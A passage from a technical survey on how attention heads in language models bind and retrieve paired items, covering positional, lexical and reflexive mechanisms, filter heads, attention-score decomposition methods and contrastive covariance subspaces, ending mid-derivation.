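Blocking attention in gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, gave further evidence that lexical queries and reflexive pointers get their content by different routes. When the answer came before the queried entity, accuracy fell to 6% after the researchers blocked the question's entity token from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that at layers 8 to 12. When the answer came last and the lexical mechanism was available, accuracy stayed at 90% even with that token blocked from attending to any entity in the list at every layer. A lexical query can use the entity named in the question directly, while a reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

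### Where each mechanism dominates

The positional mechanism dominates at the ends of a 20-group list but not in the middle. Many answers in the middle come from groups close to the one the positional code indicates, so the code still has an effect but is imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals, by contrast, raise the logit of a single item.

The mixture also depends on the answer's place within its group. If the group is a person, a style of music and an instrument, the model relies more on the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the person, more on the lexical one to retrieve the instrument, and on both to retrieve the style.

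Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ varies with the position. The other two terms each add a learned weight to one group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 parameters.

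The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the answer distributions for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. The scores below are for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. They measure how similar the predicted and actual distributions are, where 1 means identical.

| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
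|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 95% agreement. The figure compares averaged distributions, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers, and even equal probabilities score about 0.5. The researchers fitted the formula only to gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, on music and sports tasks, with scores from 0.92 to 0.96. They found the broader pattern, the same change from the ends to the middle of the list, in nine models on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks.

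A longer list also means a longer text, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group lists. The results stayed close to those without padding, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

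All nine models use RoPE in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) tested 22 models and found that those with the same positional encoding in every layer relied more on position than those that vary it between layers. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B, but 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. In every model that varies the encoding, the most common mechanism was lexical or reflexive.

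These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same training settings. The first used RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second used RoPE only in layers that attend to the nearest 128 tokens, and no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. The share of positional answers was 10.0% in the second model, compared with 17.6% in the first, and a linear probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list was 82.7%, compared with 94.8%. The probe could still identify the object paired with each box about 99% of the time. A third model, with short-range layers but RoPE in every layer, did not rely less on position. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that without positional encoding in the long-range layers, a model has more difficulty forming ordering IDs that are consistent across the whole text.

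The two designs also made different errors. When choosing among four labels that shared two of their four words, the model with RoPE throughout was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the model with RoPE only in the short-range layers. The second model was much better at returning several values for the same label (80.8% against 35.0%). These results are consistent with the models matching items differently, though the architectures could also affect these tasks in other ways.

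### Queries that carry a criterion

A query can also describe the item it should match without naming it or giving its position. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. They identified 79 *filter heads*, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, whose queries at the end of the prompt encode the criterion "is a fruit".

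To test this, they moved the queries into a prompt with a different list and a different question, such as one asking for a vehicle. The filter heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and in 86% of 512 tests the model ranked that fruit above every other item. The transfer still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit, so the query did not need to encode a particular fruit from that list and match it to similar ones.

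Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys. After moving the query, they swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the same list. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, so the keys carry the properties that the query selects for. Unlike the lookback experiments, this experiment changes queries and keys directly.

The same heads worked almost as well for finding a person by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and hardly at all for finding a rhyming word (4%). When the researchers prevented these heads from reading the list, accuracy on the original task fell from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting the items that fit a criterion depended much less on filter heads.

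Adding two queries produced a query for either criterion. Dot products make this possible:

$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}})^\top k = q_{\text{fruit}}^\top k + q_{\text{vehicle}}^\top k$$

An item that fits either criterion can therefore get a higher score than one that fits neither. The combined query selected the right item 65% of the time. But each list contained only one matching item, so the result doesn't show that the heads would give equal attention to a fruit and a vehicle in the same list.

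These queries also carried some information about the answer's position. In some failures, the model chose the item in the same position as the answer in the first list. The researchers averaged the queries from several versions of the first prompt, with the answer in different positions, which raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. They suggest that filter heads in later layers pick up position information from the output of earlier filter heads.

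When the question came before the list, moving queries between prompts almost never worked. In that case the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that fit. To test this, the researchers replaced each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text, which would remove any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, compared with 96% when it came last. When they planted the mark on a wrong item, the model chose that item.

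### Several codes for one match

These experiments show several kinds of match between queries and keys, each requiring different information in the key. Researchers who had earlier searched for a binding subspace mostly assumed that both members of a pair share one kind of label.

| What the query carries | What the key of the answer must carry |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair | The same place |
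| The entity in the question | The entity paired with the answer |
| A pointer to the answer | The answer's own identity |
| A criterion | The property that satisfies it |

Only the lexical match requires the answer's key to identify the other member of the pair. In a reflexive match, the model uses the pairing before the final query forms, so examining only that query and the answer's key would not reveal the pairing. A filter head may not need binding, because the model learned in training that a peach is a fruit.

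A single head's query can also carry more than one of these, as the leftover position information in the filter heads shows, so Lee and colleagues vary position and identity separately when they study individual heads.

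## Decomposing attention scores from a head's weights or from learned features, 2024 to 2026

The lookback and filter-head experiments started with a guess about what a query carries, such as a place in a list or a criterion, and then tested it. Another approach is to split the attention score into parts first and then work out what the parts mean. The parts can come from the singular vectors of a head's matrices, or from features that a separate network has learned to find in the residual stream. None of the studies below included a task like the box prompt, so what they show about binding is partly a matter of judgement.

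### Channels between heads in GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues designed their composition score to show from weights alone which heads pass information to each other. In GPT-2 small it mostly fails. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that heads that work together on the sentences about Mary and John did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore scored parts of a head instead of the whole. SVD splits a head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which reads the residual stream along one direction $v_a$ and writes along one direction $u_a$. For a component that feeds a later head's query, the composition score then reduces to

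$$\frac{\lVert u_a^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert_F}$$

The singular value cancels, so the score measures how strongly the later head reads the direction, not how much the earlier head writes there.

This made the connections much clearer. In one S-inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average, and the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Merullo and colleagues call such a direction a *communication channel*, a term from Elhage and colleagues. A value channel from a head that detects repeated tokens to the S-inhibition heads had two dimensions. For keys, no component stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. The box prompt depends on composition through keys, but a negative result for one pair of heads is weak evidence about keys in general.

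To test whether the model uses these channels, the researchers set one component's singular value to zero and measured the name-mover's attention to Mary minus its attention to John. The difference fell by 7 to 14% for most S-inhibition heads, though one head's component had little effect. When they kept only the best-scoring component in each head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. The channels therefore carry far more of the signal than the heads' strongest components do, but removing the other components still eliminates more than half of it.

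The team also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of $u_a$. The multiple determined whether the name-mover avoided the first or second name, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The vector came from the weights, so it couldn't carry any information about the names. The multiple expresses the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found as a single number. Patching the channel between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but it made the model prefer the other name in only 35% of cases.

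Scaling one component is enough to choose between two names, but longer lists require more components. In the team's *Laundry List* task, a prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Scaling one component could move the name-mover's attention only to the first or last object, but scaling three could also move it to the objects in between. The researchers tried every combination of scaling values on a grid and found that each position in the list had its own region of values. These regions narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

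Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, the same intervention brought accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that a three-dimensional signal can direct a head to a position in a list, much as the three-dimensional queries in Chinchilla did. It doesn't give the model a better way to find the answer, because the researchers had to know where the answer was to choose the region.

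Merullo and colleagues relate this to binding vectors, but the laundry list task doesn't test binding because its objects have no attributes. A comparable channel could carry an ordering ID to the final token in the box prompt. The method takes little compute because it needs only matrix products and no prompts. However, the researchers chose heads whose roles were already known, and they could not calculate query or key composition in models with RoPE.

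### Finding the signals behind a single act of attention

A head's weights show which channels it could use, but not which ones matter on a particular prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) combined the singular vectors of a head's QK weight matrix with activations to trace which earlier heads in GPT-2 affect that head's attention scores. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defined the tracing problem precisely. For a head that attends from one token to another, the goal is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended if those components had not written to that subspace.

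The softmax makes this hard, because an attention weight depends on every score in a nonlinear way. Franco and Crovella replace the weight with *relative attention*, which compares the score for one token with the average score for all the others:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}$$

In the numerical example with three boxes, the scores were 0.71 for O, 2.83 for Z and −0.71 for H, so the relative attention is 2.83 for Z and −0.35 for O. A token that gets more than an equal share of the attention always has positive relative attention, but positive relative attention doesn't guarantee more than an equal share. To get more than an equal share, a token needs a score whose exponential exceeds the average exponential of the other scores, and that average is at least the exponential of their average score.

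Relative attention is linear in the scores, so SVD can split it into one term for each pair of singular vectors of $W_{QK}$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_a \sigma_a\, (x_i^\top u_a)\, \big(v_a^\top (x_j - \bar{x})\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average residual stream at the other tokens. Franco and Crovella take the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total, then divide those terms among the earlier components and again keep the smallest set that does so. The directions they find are the *signals* behind the head's attention. Some terms are negative, so the ones they leave out may be large but cancel each other.

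They tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using the Mary-and-John task and two others, one about years and one about gendered pronouns. The subspaces were consistently small. Changing the signals affected the models' performance, even though it barely changed the residual stream's direction. Some signals directed the head to an *attention sink*, a token that heads attend to by default, rather than helping it retrieve anything.

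### What ACC++ adds

Relative attention, the linear substitute for the softmax, can misstate how much a change in scores affects the attention weights. In the box example, lowering the score for either O or H by 2 raises the relative attention to Z by 1. But lowering O's score raises the attention weight on Z from 0.87 to 0.96, while lowering H's raises it only to 0.89, because H already had little weight. A method based on relative attention can therefore select components that make little difference to the attention weights.

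Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, correct this in ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. They work with the attention weight itself, using its derivative

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = A_{ij}\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{m=j\} - A_{im}\big)$$

which gives little importance to a competitor that has little weight. They also search for components and directions together. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular vector. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 108 earlier heads, nine earlier MLPs and the token embedding as possible sources, and 64 singular vectors on each side, which makes 7,552 candidates per side.

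ACC++ ranks the candidates by their average effect on the attention weight as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. It then removes them in order of rank until the weight falls below a threshold. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times an equal share of attention. ACC++ repeats the procedure for the components it finds, tracing a circuit back through the model. The table gives average circuit sizes on the same task, counting components at different token positions separately.

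| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Signals, ACC | Signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals used a single singular vector. ACC++ also handles RoPE with one QK matrix per head, where ACC needed a different one for each distance. It moves the rotation into the residual-stream vectors:

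$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K\, x_j$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and $W W^{+}$ is the identity. Then $\tilde{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \tilde{x}_j$ equals the rotated dot product exactly. But the singular vectors describe the transformed vectors, so the same singular vector can correspond to different residual-stream directions at different token positions.

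ACC++ also provides evidence about the name-movers' keys in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had not examined. In one example sentence, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives away a basketball. Four heads write a signal, automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", to the "Kelly" token. An S-inhibition head writes the same signal to the final token, and the name-mover attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In the terms of the lookback experiments, the signal on "Kelly" is the address and its copy on the final token is the pointer.

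When the recipient comes first in the sentence, the name-mover head gets different signals, whose descriptions refer more generally to repeated or parallel structure. So one head can use different codes for what looks like the same task. Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

A language model wrote each signal's description from the contexts in which the signal was strongest. These descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. A signal counted as interpretable if a second model matched its description to those contexts significantly more often than to random ones. By this modest standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

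All the candidates together add up exactly to the attention score. But the selected ones are only those whose removal stops the head from attending, and they may not be enough to make it attend on their own. The circuits also stop at MLPs and don't explain why an MLP wrote a signal. This could be a serious omission for binding if an MLP turns information about the pair into an ordering ID.

Franco and colleagues' method suits binding tasks, though they didn't trace one. For a head that attends to Z in the box prompt, the method would show which earlier components wrote to the key at Z and along which directions. Tracing one prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small and about a minute on a large GPU for Gemma-2 2B. Describing the roughly 51,000 signals from the three models took about five days.

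### Writing a score as a sum over feature pairs

A head has no more singular vectors on each side than it has dimensions, and they must be perpendicular. Nothing guarantees that each one stands for a single concept, although *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found that they often do. Sparse autoencoders can learn many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used them to decompose attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. An autoencoder rewrites the residual stream as

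$$x_i = \sum_a z_{ia} f_a + b + e_i$$

where $f_a$ is the direction of a feature, $z_{ia}$ is how active it is at token $i$, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error that the features leave over. Substituting this for both tokens gives

$$q_i^\top k_j = \sum_{a,c} z_{ia}\, z_{jc}\, \big(f_a^\top W_{QK} f_c\big) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the quantity in brackets depends only on the weights, so one can compute before running any prompt how strongly two features would attract each other. The prompt determines which features are active and how strongly.

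A large score doesn't mean that the head affects the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate each head's *loading*, which is the amount that it contributes to a later feature $t$ by moving an earlier feature $s$:

$$z_{js}\, z_{it}\, \big(f_t^\top W_{OV} f_s\big)\, A_{ij}$$

In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). A fairly small group of heads had high loadings on the route that brings "B" to the answer. Their attention scores came largely from a "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B. This feature interacted with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacted with the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts.

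The researchers confirmed this by changing the keys. Reducing the "correct answer" feature at option B, and adding it at A or C, changed the model's choice. The letter is not part of this match. Kamath and colleagues had proposed that earlier heads copy "B" to the text of the option, where the later head's value vector can include it. This would be the same arrangement as the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in Tulu-13b. If so, the link between the letter and the year is already in the residual stream at "1945", and decomposing the later head's score would explain why it attended to that option but not how the model linked the letter to the year.

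Another example is closer to a lexical match. When a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed separately to the attention score. A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and query and key features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched. The two pairs interacted little, so the head needs at least two dimensions for this comparison.

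In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in about 3 to 10% of the model's heads, without editing anything outside the QK circuit. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers prevented the other heads from changing their attention, fewer than half as many edits were enough to produce the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

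Some feature pairs match because the model learned the connection in training. When Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads scores "yellow" with "banana" higher than "red" with "banana", while another group does the reverse. The model can't handle the box prompt this way, because no fixed weight between "jam" and "Z" would still be right when the next prompt puts the jam in box O.

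Feature pairs could show whether a head finds Z by order or by a lexical match, but Kamath and colleagues leave entity binding to future work. They don't report how much of the score comes from error terms overall. In the multiple-choice example, errors prevented them from tracing how information from the question helps produce the "correct answer" feature. Explaining why a head favours Z over O and H would also require comparing the terms for all three, and the researchers still look for such competition by hand.

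The method requires trained autoencoders for every layer, and the number of feature pairs to consider grows quickly. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, each head has 10,000 pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the work by retraining the model to attend to fewer tokens. In GPT-2, accounting for 90% of the attribution then required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs (pairs of tokens within a head) and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the resulting explanation describes the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original.

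### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including information that a given attention layer doesn't use. Another approach trains two sparse dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention weights, so they need not represent variation that doesn't affect attention. A second round of training learns a mask that removes as many feature pairs as possible. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that used such a mask, and Lee and colleagues describe its purpose as detecting matching features.

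In GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 2,400 query features and another of 2,400 key features give about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head in a single layer. The mask can remove more than 99.9% of these combinations while keeping the attention pattern close to the original. Replacing the true pattern with the reconstructed one hardly affects the model's predictions, but this is a lenient test because removing one layer's attention pattern entirely also does limited damage.

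On the sentences about Mary and John, the strongest feature pair for one name-mover head combined a query feature that promotes attention to names with a general key feature for names. This pair explains why the head attends to a name, but not why it attends to Mary rather than John. To reveal binding, a dictionary would need features that distinguish two items of the same kind, and training on ordinary text may not produce them. The experiments did not include a binding task. The method is also hard to scale because it must build every combination of query and key features before the mask can reduce the set, and the number of combinations grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes.

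### Browsing heads with HeadVis

Each prompt in these examples shows only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool that combines feature-pair attributions with a head's attention patterns over a large body of text. They used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

One is an induction head that works on rhyme. It attends from the word "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound, and the key at the line break contains a feature that marks it as coming after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The key describes the preceding word rather than its own token, as the key at Z must for a lexical match in the box prompt. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match the first item of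 one list with the first item of another, which looks like matching by order.

The head from the multiple-choice example also played a role in other texts, where its keys contained different features for content the model had marked as relevant, and its queries contained features for being about to produce that content. Several of these key features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. Two tokens can therefore have different residual stream vectors but nearly the same key, which is a reason to examine keys directly.

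Another head was hard to understand from the words alone. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one did not, the head attended more from the country to the misplaced city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign.

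In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the token "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition in a large model, through a token whose meaning is unrelated to the match. It is good evidence that keys can carry information about other tokens, although here the information is about a topic rather than a pair.

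The remaining head shows how an explanation based on feature pairs can be incomplete. It has three unrelated functions, one of which connects the two tokens of a year. The attributions suggested that it does this for any year from 1000 to 1999, but tests on every year showed strong attention only up to 1986. Someone who identified an ordering ID from a few prompts could similarly fail to notice that the head stops using it partway through a list.

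Luger and colleagues have not applied HeadVis to binding, and they don't report what share of the scores their features explain. The tool examines one query and one key at a time, so it can't show competition between several keys. It uses a dictionary of 10 million features, which few researchers could train themselves. The public release contains the interface, which users have to connect to their own model and features. Lee and colleagues need no trained features, but they need to know in advance which property to vary.

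## Binding subspaces from matched and mismatched query-key pairs, 2026

Suppose a head attends from the final token of the box prompt to Z. The query and key might match because both carry "second", because both carry "jam", or both. To separate these possibilities, Lee and colleagues choose a property, collect query-key pairs that agree on it and pairs that don't, and find the directions in which the two groups differ. This requires only averages and one SVD per property, with no trained dictionary or gradient descent.

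### The difference between two averages

For a query $q$ and a key $k$ from the same head, the outer product $qk^\top$ is a $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$ table that contains every query coordinate multiplied by every key coordinate. The *positive covariance* $C^+$ is the average of this table over pairs that match on the chosen property, and the *negative covariance* $C^-$ is the average over pairs that don't. The *contrastive covariance* is the difference:

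$$\Delta C = C^+ - C^- = \mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top \mid \text{mismatch}\big]$$

The dot product $q \cdot k$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $qk^\top$, so the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ sum to the average difference in dot product between matched and mismatched pairs.

To see what the subtraction removes, write $z_1$ for the chosen property and $z_2$ for another one that the head also compares. Suppose that both contribute linearly:

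$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2'$$

If the two properties are independent and average to zero, the products that mix them average to zero as well. The positive covariance is then

$$C^+ = Q_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{match}\big]\, K_1^\top + Q_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[z_2 z_2'^\top\big]\, K_2^\top$$

and the negative covariance has the same second term, as long as $z_2$ and $z_2'$ are related in the same way in both groups. Lee and colleagues ensure this by holding the other variables fixed while the chosen one goes from matched to mismatched. The second term cancels, which leaves

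$$\Delta C = Q_1 \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{mismatch}\big] \Big) K_1^\top$$

The rows of this matrix correspond to query coordinates and the columns to key coordinates. In the SVD, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$, the directions in $U$ therefore come from $Q_1$ and describe how queries encode the property. The directions in $V$ come from $K_1$ and describe how keys encode it. The two sets can be quite different, whereas a single PCA of queries and keys together would give only one set.

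The subtraction resembles the statistical method in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), which finds directions in which a target dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. That method handles one kind of vector and so produces one basis, and the user has to choose how heavily to penalise background variance.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a more closely related method in *PRISM-Δ*, which makes a model pay more attention to marked parts of a prompt. They record the key at an answer token with no question, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In the formula above, they replace the query with the key from the no-question condition. They prove that a direction in the no-question keys drops out, however strong it is, if it covaries equally with the keys from the other two conditions, and that this holds for any finite sample. The same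 algebra works for queries and keys. It guarantees only that equal contributions cancel, so the researcher still has to design prompts that make them equal.

### A two-dimensional example

Let the query be $(z_1, z_2)$ and the key $(2z_1', z_2')$, where every $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. We want the subspace for $z_1$. In matched pairs $z_1' = z_1$, in mismatched pairs $z_1' = -z_1$, and $z_2$ and $z_2'$ are independent of each other and of everything else. The outer product is

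$$qk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2z_1z_1' & z_1z_2' \\ 2z_2z_1' & z_2z_2' \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is always 2 in matched pairs and always −2 in mismatched ones. The other three average to zero in both groups. So

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank one, and its singular value of 4 corresponds to the first query axis and the first key axis. The dot product is $2 + z_2z_2'$ for a matched pair and $-2 + z_2z_2'$ for a mismatched one, so the average gap between the two is also 4.

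Suppose the researcher carelessly chooses pairs so that $z_2$ matches whenever $z_1$ does but is still random in the mismatched pairs. The bottom right entry becomes 1, and the SVD gives two dimensions for a one-dimensional property. This matters for binding because the correct box in an ordinary prompt matches the question in several ways at once.

A large singular value doesn't guarantee an effect on attention either. If we exchange the two coordinates of the key, so that it becomes $(z_2', 2z_1')$, the 4 moves to the top right corner and the singular value stays the same. But the first query axis is now paired with the second key axis, and the dot product never multiplies those two coordinates together, so the average gap is zero. The contrast detects a property that queries and keys both carry but that the head doesn't compare. Only an intervention, or at least a look at the scores themselves,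 can rule this out. The singular values also depend on the choice of coordinates for queries and keys.

### A toy model with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention models for which they knew the right answer. Each item in the context had a label and two hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ dimensions. A separate query token carried the two variables of one item, and the model had to return that item's label. The embeddings had 32 dimensions and the heads had 8 or 16. The variables were discrete in one version of the task and drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the other.

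Counting singular values up to 99% of the squared norm of $\Delta C$ gave the correct rank for each variable, as long as $r_1 + r_2$ was no larger than the head dimension.

They then swapped the $z_1$ and $z_2$ components of two items' keys, which shifted attention from one item to the other. Swapping the components in random subspaces of the same size had less effect. The difference in effect shrank as $r_1 + r_2$ approached the head dimension, because swapping a random subspace that large replaces nearly the whole key. The comparison is therefore informative only when the subspaces are small relative to the head dimension.

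In the toy model, the researchers could also inspect how the head combines the variables. If $z_q$ and $z_k$ are the hidden variables at the query and at the key, stacked into single vectors, then apart from the noise and the label

$$q^\top k = z_q^\top G\, z_k$$

where $G$ depends only on the embeddings and on the head's weights. An entry of $G$ says how strongly one coordinate of the query's variables interacts with one coordinate of the key's variables.

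With continuous variables and enough dimensions in the head, $G$ had a strong diagonal, meaning that each coordinate of $z_1$ interacted almost only with itself, even though the task defined $z_1$ as a single variable. Lee and colleagues call this a *feature split*. The contrastive covariance still returned one subspace with the right number of dimensions, so the split can't be detected from that result alone. The same could happen in a language model, where a "lexical" subspace might consist of separate comparisons for, say, whether the word is a food and what letter it starts with.

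When $r_1 + r_2$ was larger than the head dimension, the model compressed both variables into fewer dimensions than they needed, which is called *superposition*, and $G$ had large off-diagonal entries. If two five-dimensional variables share an eight-dimensional head and each keeps its full rank, their subspaces must overlap in at least two dimensions. Swapping one variable then also changes part of the other, and the recovered ranks are no longer reliable. Lee and colleagues think the head can still work despite the overlap because the softmax gives most of the attention to the highest score, so a little interference does no harm.

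The toy model shows superposition inside one head's query-key space, but not how often this happens in real models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues that several attention functions often share a head and that a single function can be spread across several heads. Its evidence includes output features to which many heads contribute, and a constructed case in which two heads hold five functions. This is superposition among heads, however, rather than within one head's query-key space. A language model's head usually has far more dimensions than a head in the toy model, but it may also have far more to compare.

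### Two contrasts for the box prompt

The tests on language models used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. The details below are for Llama. For binding, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts like the box prompt, each with nine pairs of an item and a box. They kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box with at least 30% accuracy, where guessing among the nine boxes would give 11%. The queries came from the last token and the keys from the box letters.

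Order and identity both lead to Z in an ordinary prompt, so comparing the correct box with the others would mix the two signals, as in the careless version of the two-dimensional example. Lee and colleagues therefore built a separate contrast for each signal.

For the **ordering** subspace, they used the same nine items in every prompt, shuffled their order and always asked about the jam. The positive pairs join the query with the key at the correct box, whose place in the list matches the jam's, and the negative pairs join it with the keys at the other boxes. The jam's place therefore varies across prompts while the query's lexical content stays the same.

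This doesn't remove the lexical signal entirely. The correct box is always the jam's box, so the average key in the positive pairs contains "jam" and the average key in the negative pairs doesn't. If the lexical part of the query is constant, that difference can add at most one direction to $\Delta C$. The researchers also ran the later interventions on questions about items they had not used to build the contrast, where a direction specific to jam should be of little use.

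For the **lexical** subspace, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried item throughout, so that the jam in box Z became a pen in box Z. The positive pairs join the original query with the key at Z in the original prompt, and the negative pairs join it with the key at Z in the copy:

$$\Delta C_{\text{lex}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, q_{\text{jam}} \big( k_{Z \mid \text{jam}} - k_{Z \mid \text{pen}} \big)^\top \Big]$$

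The box has the same letter and the same place in the list in both prompts, so any information about these in the key cancels, leaving only the item's effect on the key. This is the cleaner of the two contrasts. It can find a difference only if the key at Z carries information about the item before it, so it directly tests the K-composition that the minimal circuit for the box prompt would need.

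*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* takes a simpler approach and averages queries and keys over 100 prompts with random words to get a direction for each binding ID. The averaging is meant to remove lexical variation, so it couldn't have revealed a lexical subspace.

### The size of the two subspaces

The ordering contrast usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical contrast rank 9 or 10. Individual heads differed, but in each case the rank levelled off once the prompts contained enough items. Heads in these models have 128 dimensions, so the two subspaces together take up about a tenth of them.

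The low rank of the ordering subspace is informative. Suppose that a prompt is equally likely to ask about any of $n$ places, that all the other boxes count equally as mismatches, and that only place links the queries with the keys. If $o_g$ is the average query for place $g$ and $p_g$ is the average key there, the definition reduces to

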